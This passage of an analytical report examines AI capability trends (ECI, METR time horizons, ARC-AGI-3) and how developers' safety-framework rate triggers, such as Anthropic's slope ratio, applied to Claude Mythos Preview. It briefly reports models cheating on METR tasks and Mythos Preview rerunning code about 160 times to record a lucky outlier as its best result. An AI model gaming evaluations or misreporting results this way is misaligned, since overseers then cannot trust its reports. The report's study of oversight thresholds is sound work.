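Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to record-setting reasoning models and other record-setting models, using data from 1 September 2026. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year, and other models gained 6. When o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models. If the two lines are extended backwards, they cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024, before anyone had released a reasoning model. A single trend line that can change slope but can't jump would therefore bend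 too early, even if nothing had changed until September 2024.

However, progress also sped up among models without reasoning. In the same data, the record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the next year, models without reasoning gained another 11 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months. If GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of other developers' models, some of the rise in 2024 was those developers catching up.

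Developers had passed GPT-4 by the middle of 2024, but the record score kept rising by about 14 points a year until at least June 2026. Catching up with GPT-4 can't explain those later gains, so a lasting change in slope is more likely than a brief recovery from a slow year.

### Comparing curves by their predictions

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures:

- the ECI;
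- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- an index that combines several mathematics tests;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

It compared how well eight curves predicted unseen scores up to six months ahead. Three were the single straight line, the line with one bend, and the separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five steepen over time, ranging from a curve that speeds up very slowly to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

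The separate lines gave the best predictions on the first three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off step up and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The acceleration also appeared when Epoch AI used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead of only record-setting models.

To test the ranking, Epoch AI repeated the comparison after leaving out single models or a tenth of the data. Several of the steepening curves did about as well as the separate lines on individual measures. The evidence for an acceleration is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular growth rate, and it remains unclear whether the slope will keep rising. None of the eight curves levels off, so the comparison couldn't have favoured a plateau.

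The separate lines use information about how developers trained each model, which isn't in the scores. A forecaster who knew that reasoning mattered could have started a new line as soon as o1-mini came out, while someone watching only the scores would have needed several more releases to find the new slope. But Epoch AI chose to divide the models this way after seeing that the division mattered.

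On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best. This may be because developers have not focused their recent training on working with so few attempts and no tools. Another possible reason is that the record before reasoning models is short.

### Level and slope as forecasts

The table uses Epoch AI's September 2026 scores to compare a snapshot forecast with a trend forecast before and after the break. The snapshot forecast assumes the record score stays the same. The trend forecast extends a straight line through the record-setting models, starting with GPT-4 in the first row and o1-mini in the second.

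| Forecast made | Forecast for | Snapshot | Trend | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of September 2024 | August 2025 | 130 | 131 | 150 (GPT-5) |
| August 2025 | June 2026 | 150 | 162 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |

In the first case, the slope was almost useless because it came mostly from GPT-4's long lead, and the jump came from a technique that no released model had yet used. In the second, the trend's forecast for ten months ahead was within half a point, while the snapshot's was more than 12 points too low. A forecaster at the time would have had slightly different scores and would have had to choose o1-mini as the start of the second trend line.

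Ho and colleagues reported a much smaller forecast error for a trend line drawn in September 2024, probably because it had a different starting point. On their scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 fifteen months later, a gain of about 0.17 a year. That is only half the slope they found before the break, so their line probably also included weaker models from before GPT-4. Including those models makes the slope steeper and the forecast more accurate, but this improvement is unrelated to reasoning.

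The separate lines also show how much of the change came from an initial step and how much from a steeper slope. By August 2025, the reasoning line was 11.7 points above the extended line for other models, with 4.7 points from the step and 7.0 from the slope. The slope's share grows every month, so a team that treated the first reasoning models as a one-off improvement would have underestimated later ones by a growing amount.

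### Measurement errors and checkable tasks

The measures that show an acceleration score many of the same models, and both the ECI and the mathematics index include FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. METR's tasks are a more independent check, but errors in METR's data are largest for the newest models, where they affect the slope most.

METR (2026) found that a modelling mistake had inflated the time horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. Correcting it lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. When METR (2026) introduced its larger suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, and had estimated the rest.

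Cheating is another source of error. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

These errors are too small to explain most of the recent growth. On METR's original suite, the record rose from 22 minutes for o1-preview in September 2024 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 118 days. Lowering the Opus 4.5 figure by 20% lengthens the doubling time to 130 days, still well below the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. An error of this size could still make a 40% acceleration look noticeably larger or smaller.

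A more serious objection is that the acceleration may be limited to work where success is easy to check. Epoch AI notes that the three measures showing acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, because computers can check many of the answers automatically.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that led the ECI, met the standard expected of an employee. The results are evidence of how well the models do such work, but not of how fast models are improving at it, so they neither confirm nor refute an acceleration outside programming and mathematics.

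### The forecast of a plateau

The recent rise could also be the steep middle of an S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to METR's horizons with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. METR objects that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Models released since then contradict that S-curve. Its ceiling of about four hours corresponds to about six on METR's newer suite, which gives longer horizons for recent models. Metavert lists METR's current estimates:

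| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 3.1 to 12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55.1 |

Only the last interval lies entirely above six hours, but one model above a ceiling is enough to disprove it. An exponential that starts from GPT-5 and doubles every 131 days gives about 13 hours for April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared. Those 13 hours fall within Mythos Preview's interval. The S-curve fitted the old data far better than the exponential but gave the worse forecast.

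Ge and colleagues' other model, a product of S-curves, is harder to test. In their fit to METR's data, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the boost from reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. The model stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levels off, so results from earlier releases can't distinguish the two forecasts.

METR's suite can't settle the matter for later releases. Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

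The ECI is a rough substitute. If base ability has already levelled off, the horizon can at most double after reasoning's inflection point in June 2026. One doubling corresponds to roughly 5 ECI points, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year.

No model beat Claude Fable 5's June score of 162.5 before 1 September, by which time Epoch AI's trend line had reached 165, so the index looked as though it might be levelling off. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's line predicted 165 to 167 for the weeks in which the model joined the index. A four-point gain still fits under the possible ceiling, but leaves little room. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places, which makes a plateau even less likely.

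Revisions to the index complicate this comparison. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166, a difference of about seven weeks of progress at the current rate. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how Epoch AI calculates the index. Anyone checking a forecast should therefore use the same version of the index as the forecaster did.

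Progress could also slow without stopping. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have been growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. GPT-6 Astra's score shows no sign of this yet, but one result close to the trend line isn't enough to rule out a gradual slowdown.

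### Jumps on single tests

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3*. Humans could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

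The general index shows no comparable jump. Epoch AI's trend line rises by about 9.5 points between mid-March and mid-November, as it does over any other eight months, and GPT-6 Astra's score was close to that line. The ECI formula shows what it would take for such steady progress to produce the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores. For a score to rise from 1% to 70%, the benchmark's slope α and the capability gain Δ*C* must satisfy

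$$\alpha\,\Delta C = \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 5.4$$

With a gain of 9.5 points, the slope α would have to be about 0.57. The original ARC-AGI, already a steep benchmark, has a slope of 0.21. At that slope, the same rise would take 26 points, or almost two years. Either ARC-AGI-3 is nearly three times as steep as ARC-AGI, or models gained the skills it tests much faster than they gained general ability, and both may be partly true.

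In March, the level and slope of the ARC-AGI-3 scores were both close to zero, so neither gave any warning. The ECI trend correctly predicted further general progress, but forecasters couldn't use it to predict when scores on this test would rise. They would have needed the benchmark's difficulty and how steeply its scores rise with capability, which are hard to estimate when every model fails.

Earlier tests provided a better clue. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3% on the benchmark in May 2025. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. Scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems rose even faster. *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, published by The Decoder, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved under 10% of them and Claude Fable 5 solved 88%. According to Epoch AI's data, these two models were released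 less than seven months apart and had ECI scores of 150 and 162.5. Mantell and Stewart describe a similar rise in Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. The best models had trouble beating it at first, but six months later they won more than nine runs in ten on the basic setting.

The selection problem applies to these examples too, because people notice the tests that models suddenly master. In Epoch AI's EBR-bench, models play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. By July 2026, their scores had not suddenly jumped, and there was little evidence that they learned from experience.

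A dangerous ability that improved as the skills in ARC-AGI-3 did could go from almost absent to fairly reliable in eight months without any change in the ECI's rate of growth.

### AI's share of AI research

The share of AI research that AI does is a risk factor, and it has risen more abruptly than the ECI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Over those six months, Epoch AI's trend line for the ECI rose about 7 points, its usual pace.

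*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a slower rise in a different measure. Among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed 23% without help in March and 46% in October. This is the success rate on tasks researchers gave to agents, whereas Anthropic's figure is a share of the company's research work.

Measurements from early 2026 were accurate when taken but would have been poor guides to the rest of the year. Anthropic's February figure suggested that Claude led a negligible share of research, and OpenAI's March figure suggested that agents failed at more than three-quarters of these tasks. A team that assumed these values would change little, or that a share under 1% left years to prepare, would have been badly wrong within months.

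A smooth improvement in ability can produce a sudden rise in the share of work that AI leads. Suppose researchers delegate a kind of task only when an agent succeeds at least 80% of the time. As success rises from 70% to 79%, AI's share of those tasks stays at zero, and at 80% researchers hand over the whole category. If many categories reach that threshold at about the same time, the total share jumps. OpenAI's results differ by category, with success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models. Tracking success by category could therefore reveal a coming rise before it appears in the total share.

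The share of work that AI leads is also different from how much AI speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the same work would take 74% as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. On that simple assumption, AI would have to lead 50% of the work to double the speed.

The date when the share led by AI would reach 50% depends on the scale used to extend the trend. The share was 1% in February and 26% in August, and a straight line through those points reaches 50% in February 2027. If the odds (the share led by AI divided by the share led by people) instead keep growing by the same factor each month, the share reaches 50% in October 2026. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which projection is better, and the four months between the two dates are a large part of the time a team would have to prepare.

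## Level and rate triggers in safety frameworks, and the case of Claude Mythos Preview

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks in which they promise stronger safeguards once a model passes certain thresholds. Some thresholds concern what a model can do now, so a single measurement can show whether the model has crossed them. Others concern how fast AI is progressing, which requires measurements over time. In April 2026, Anthropic applied both kinds to Claude Mythos Preview and published much of its reasoning.

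### Triggers that ask what a model can do

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two level triggers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview defines them. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can significantly help expert-backed teams create new weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

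Anthropic can't tell with confidence whether its recent models have reached CB-1, so it applies the safeguards as if they had. This works like the margin in a snapshot rule. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was below CB-2 because experts who tested the model found it weak at novel approaches and at separating feasible plans from infeasible ones. The same judgement was harder two months later for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) places that model near the CB-2 border. In one exercise, teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 did better overall than teams with specialists in the subject.

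Developers differ more over cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three main frameworks. OpenAI's lower cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model's help would add. Anthropic has had no cyber threshold since it dropped the category in February 2026.

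To compare such thresholds, Anterola and colleagues convert them into expected yearly harm:

$$\text{added harm} = \sum_j \Big[(N_j P_j h_j)_{\text{with AI}} - (N_j P_j h_j)_{\text{without AI}}\Big]$$

For each type of attack *j*, *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from a success. Most of the inputs are their own rough assumptions, so the dollar figures are only illustrations. Their proposed minimum trigger is simpler and doesn't require a history of scores. It goes off if a model completes even one run of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed six runs out of ten and GPT-5.5 two out of ten, so both would have set it off.

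Cyber skill was also the main reason Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and offered it instead to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. The most consequential judgement about the model was therefore about its level of cyber skill, for which Anthropic had no formal trigger.

A general capability index would have been a poor substitute for a measure specific to cyber capability. Anthropic later tested how often its models could turn known bugs in Firefox into full working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of trials and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, though the two models were only 2.8 points apart on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index.

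### Triggers that ask how fast progress runs

All three developers use a rate trigger for AI that automates AI research. They fear a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Anterola and colleagues consider it infeasible to model the harm from such a loop, because nothing like it has happened before. The table summarises the wording they compared in July 2026.

| Developer | Version | Rate trigger |
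|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, with automation a plausible cause |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Progress substantially faster than historical rates because developers used the model |

OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would have to take about four weeks to meet the trigger. Anthropic's trigger applies if the company observes or expects the doubling. Cotra describes the baseline as the fastest sustained rate in the years before AI contributed much. If progress ran at 10 points a year for most of that period and 15 in its best sustained stretch, using the faster rate would raise the trigger from 20 points a year to 30.

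A doubled rate means two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, an ordinary year might bring three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, which together equal a ninefold increase in computing. A year at the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold increase, because two ordinary years multiply by nine twice. Doubling researchers' output would fall well short of doubling the rate of progress, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

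Anthropic's threshold for AI research also has a level condition. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.

Anthropic requires automation to be a plausible cause of the faster progress because a developer that doubles its pace by buying more chips has not started a feedback loop. Anterola and colleagues think a faster rate could justify extra safeguards whatever its cause. Defenders have less time to prepare for a dangerous model that arrives sooner.

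### The slope ratio

Anthropic used to rely on single measurements to show that its models were below the AI research threshold. It gave them a suite of research tasks, and a model that failed these presumably lacked the skills to speed up research dramatically. Mythos Preview beat the highest human thresholds on every task except building a compiler, where it passed 77% of the complex tests, short of the 90% threshold. On another task, it made code for AI chips run 399 times faster, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of human work. Anthropic concluded that the suite could no longer show that a model was below the AI research threshold.

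Evaluators can still use a saturated suite to compare models if the measurements are consistent. In June, Anthropic discovered that one task, which involved speeding up the training of a small language model, had used different processors from one run to the next. When Anthropic repeated the task on fixed hardware, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose by 59% and Claude Opus 4.6's by 2%.

In April, Anthropic therefore added a rate measure, the slope ratio. It scored about 300 models on the AECI, using hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and kept only those of its own models that had set a new record. It then fitted one straight line to the earlier records and another to the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier slope. It did this three times, with the break between earlier and later records at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios from 1.86 to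 4.3.

A single high score can produce a range that wide without any change in the underlying slope. Suppose progress runs at *b* points a year throughout and the newest model adds a one-off step of *J* points. If the later line covers the last *T* years, then

$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{b + J/T}{b} = 1 + \frac{J}{bT}$$

With a trend of 16 points a year and a step of 5 points, the ratio is 2.9 over two months, 1.9 over four months and 1.3 over a year. Moving the break closer to the newest model raises the ratio because it spreads the same step over less time.

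Anthropic tested how robust its result was by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index at each past release, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. The upward bend remained, but its size varied significantly with the data and method. The index was also least certain at Mythos Preview's level of capability, where it mattered most, because few of the benchmarks were that hard. Anthropic said it did not know whether the new slope would continue.

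### Testing Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward but denied that AI had doubled the pace of progress. It generally treated the slope as a screening test. If overall progress had not accelerated, AI could not be accelerating it, and if progress had, Anthropic would look for the cause.

The first half of that reasoning has a gap. Suppose AI makes research 1.5 times as productive while slower growth in computing power cuts progress by a third. The two effects cancel, so the slope stays the same even though progress depends far more on AI than before. If computing power then returned to its old growth rate, progress would suddenly be 1.5 times as fast.

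One of Anthropic's four reasons for its conclusion was that human researchers had made the advances behind Mythos Preview. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had not given them significant help. This is the most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic keeps the details of the advance secret and shared more of them only with external reviewers. Interviews are also better at establishing who had an idea than how soon it would have worked without AI. If models had helped engineers run experiments faster, they could have made a human idea work months sooner without anyone mentioning them when describing the discovery.

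A more fundamental argument concerned timing. The slope up to Mythos Preview measures how fast Anthropic built it with help from earlier models, while the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview will contribute to later models. Anthropic argued that even if AI had caused the bend, an earlier model would have been responsible.

Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, each 8 points better than the last, and model 5 then doubles the pace of research. The scores of models 1 to 5 all lie on a straight line. No one can measure the doubling until model 6 arrives, after three months instead of six, and the developer has been using model 5 all that time. The slope when model 5 came out would have given no information about the model's effect on research, whether it was normal or abnormal.

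Anthropic's argument is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that the new model is below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues conclude from the same delay that if progress has already accelerated enough to cross a threshold, it will probably go faster still, because the developer can now use the better model as well. The delay also means a developer can't rely on the slope to judge a model before using it internally. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before it published the slope ratio.

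Since the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration, Anthropic also needed a forecast. In a survey, its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI (the geometric mean of their answers). Anthropic estimated that overall progress would speed up by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Reaching a factor of two would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

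These figures imply how weakly Anthropic thinks progress depends on productivity. If the speed of progress is proportional to productivity raised to some power ε, and a 40-fold gain is needed for a doubling, then

$$40^{\varepsilon} = 2 \;\Rightarrow\; \varepsilon \approx 0.19, \qquad 4^{0.19} \approx 1.3$$

On this reading, Mythos Preview would speed up progress by about 30%. With an ε of 0.5, the same survey result would mean that progress doubles in speed. Anthropic didn't publish its estimates of ε, and the survey answers varied widely and measured only what staff believed. Unlike the slope ratio, though, the forecast addresses the right question.

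The remaining reason came from claims inside the company that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed these up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This is good evidence that first impressions were too enthusiastic. But Anthropic acknowledges that it investigated only positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

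Anthropic based its final decision mainly on its staff's daily use of the model, and less on these four reasons. In that use, Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one case the model reran identical code about 160 times in search of a lucky measurement and recorded an outlier as its new best result. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffold.

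Anthropic introduced a rate measure because its single measurements had saturated. The rate measure raised an alarm, and Anthropic then based its decision mainly on a less formal single measurement. It was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### A common rule for developers

Anterola and colleagues propose a rate trigger that outsiders could apply to any developer. It compares a new record-setting model with an earlier one from the same company:

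$$r = \frac{C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}}{t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}}}, \qquad \text{crossed if } \frac{r}{r_0} \ge 5 \text{ and } t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}} \ge 3 \text{ months}$$

Here *C* is the model's score, *t* its release date and *r*<sub>0</sub> the baseline rate. If the previous record is less than three months old, the rule uses the most recent record that is at least three months old.

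They tested the rule on Mythos Preview, reading the scores off Anthropic's graph. The model scored 161. Opus 4.6 had scored 152, but only 61 days earlier, so the comparison was with Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 and was 134 days older than Mythos Preview:

$$r = \frac{161-145}{134}\times 365 \approx 43.6 \text{ points a year}, \qquad r_0 = \frac{138-122}{357}\times 365 \approx 16.4$$

The baseline is the slope from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio is 2.66, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. It would have needed a score of about 175.

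The factor of five comes from OpenAI's framework. Anterola and colleagues reconcile it with Anthropic's factor of two by comparing how much progress each requires beyond the old trend. A year at twice the baseline rate adds one extra baseline year of progress, or 16.4 points. Three months at five times the baseline rate adds the same amount, since the extra progress is four times what a quarter of a year would normally bring.

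A developer that progressed at twice the baseline rate for four years would end up 65 points above its old trend without ever crossing the fivefold threshold, but Anthropic's rule would detect the change after a year if AI was the likely cause. A CUSUM adds up the excess over the old trend, so it would catch both a short burst and a long, moderate acceleration. The fivefold rule is easier to audit, and Anterola and colleagues intend it only as a minimum that every developer should be willing to accept.

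Like Anthropic's slope ratio, the result depends heavily on where the comparison starts:

| Compared with | Days before Mythos Preview | Points a year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 407 | 20.6 | 1.26 |

The last row extends their calculation using the same scores. Anthropic's record rose by only 7 points in the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, a rate of about 9 points a year. Part of the steep rise to Mythos Preview therefore made up for a slow period. The baseline trend, continued from Claude 3 Opus, would have reached about 156 by April 2026, about 5 points below Mythos Preview's score.

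### Why the baseline must stay fixed

A developer that keeps updating its baseline may never detect a gradual acceleration. Suppose progress speeds up by half every year:

| Year | Points a year | Ratio to first year | Ratio to previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.0 | – |
| 2 | 24 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 36 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 54 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 81 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

Progress passes twice the baseline in year 3 and five times the baseline in year 5 if the baseline is the first year, but it never passes either threshold if each year is compared with the one before. Anterola and colleagues therefore want a fixed baseline period, either 2018–2024, which Anthropic formerly specified, or 2024 alone, as in OpenAI's framework. The longer period gives a more precise slope. If progress had already accelerated by 2024, using that year alone would raise the baseline and make the threshold harder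 to cross.

The version of the index has to stay fixed too, because Anthropic recalculates all the scores each time it adds models and benchmarks. By June, the highest score for any version of Mythos Preview was 158.9, about 2 points below the figure in the April calculation. If the other scores had stayed the same, this drop would have lowered the ratio from 2.66 to 2.3.

### How release dates can hide a crossing

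The rule ideally uses the date when a model became available inside the company, but outsiders often know only the release date, so a developer can make progress look slower by delaying the announcement. Suppose a new model is 21 points better than its predecessor and is ready three months after it. That is 84 points a year, or 5.1 times the baseline, so the model crosses the threshold. If the developer waits another two months to announce it, the apparent rate falls to about 50 points a year and the ratio to 3.1.

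The delay needn't be deliberate. Anthropic published its results for Mythos Preview six weeks after it began using an early version internally. Counting from Opus 4.5's release to that first internal use gives 92 days instead of 134, which would raise the ratio from 2.66 to 3.9. This overstates the ratio, because Anthropic presumably also used Opus 4.5 before releasing it, and the early version of Mythos Preview may have been weaker than the final one. Still, a few weeks' difference in timing can change the ratio substantially. Anterola and colleagues suggest that external auditors may need to measure models before release.

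A rule based on releases would miss a model that a company kept entirely internal. In this case, Anthropic published the scores of a model that it did not release generally, so outsiders could include it in the calculation, but the proposed formula would not have required the company to publish them.

### What the next models showed

Nine days after publishing its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that the company openly ranked it below Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, were both on the trend line from before Mythos Preview.

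The two results show that Anthropic's publicly available models were still improving at about the old pace, so someone who followed only those models would have seen no cause for alarm. They don't show that the jump was a fluke. The slope ratio uses only record-setting models, and neither of the two models behind these results set a record, so Anthropic left the ratio unchanged.

The next models in the Mythos class and the Opus class were more informative:

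| Model | AECI score | 95% interval | Position relative to the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 158.9 | 156.2 to 162.8 | above |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April) | 154.1 | – | on the line |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | – | on the line |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | above |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | above |

The scores for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 come from a smaller set of 11 evaluations, on which Mythos Preview scored 158.3.

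Mythos 5's score was still above the old trend line, by about as much as Mythos Preview's had been. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as on trend in the summary of its June assessment, but explains in more detail that progress had continued at its old slope from a higher level, as in a level break. It concluded that the result was inconsistent with a compounding acceleration, in which each model would move further from the old trend.

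The scores support this conclusion only in part. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview after 63 days. The gain would have been 2.8 points at the baseline rate of 16.4 points a year, 5.6 at twice that rate, and 9.3 if Anthropic had kept up the rate between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −3 to 8 points. It is therefore unlikely that the steepest slope from April continued, but a doubling of the baseline rate is entirely possible.

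Two months was also too short to test the backward-looking problem. Mythos Preview had been available inside Anthropic for three and a half months when Mythos 5 came out, so it could have helped with only the last part of Mythos 5's development. METR tested Mythos 5 before release and judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but METR's tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on what the model could do.

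In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend, so the jump was not confined to the Mythos class. Anthropic did not interpret the score as a further change of slope and called the picture "not conclusive". Its internal measures showed no sudden change in how much AI was speeding up its research. In June it had described that speedup as "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI, but in July it wrote only "short of".

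Anthropic again left the slope ratio unchanged because it treated Opus 5 as not advancing the frontier. Opus 5 nominally had the highest score so far, but Anthropic considered the model statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. The intervals for Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview also overlap, yet Anthropic counted Mythos 5 as a new record. With so few points in the series, developers need to decide in advance which models will count as advancing the frontier.

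On September 1, Anthropic released another model in the class. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as an advance on the frontier in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. In October, METR estimated that progress on the AECI was about twice as fast as before. dprkay still found a steeper slope after allowing for a one-time jump when the Mythos models arrived.

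The April alarm marked a lasting change of level, since no later model in the Mythos class returned to the old trend line. By October it was also likely that the slope had increased, although the April measurements could not have established this and the June results had seemed to be evidence against it. METR's central estimate is close to the rate at which Anthropic's threshold applies, but its interval extends well below that rate. Even a precise estimate of two would not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the company would still have to determine how much of the acceleration came from AI.
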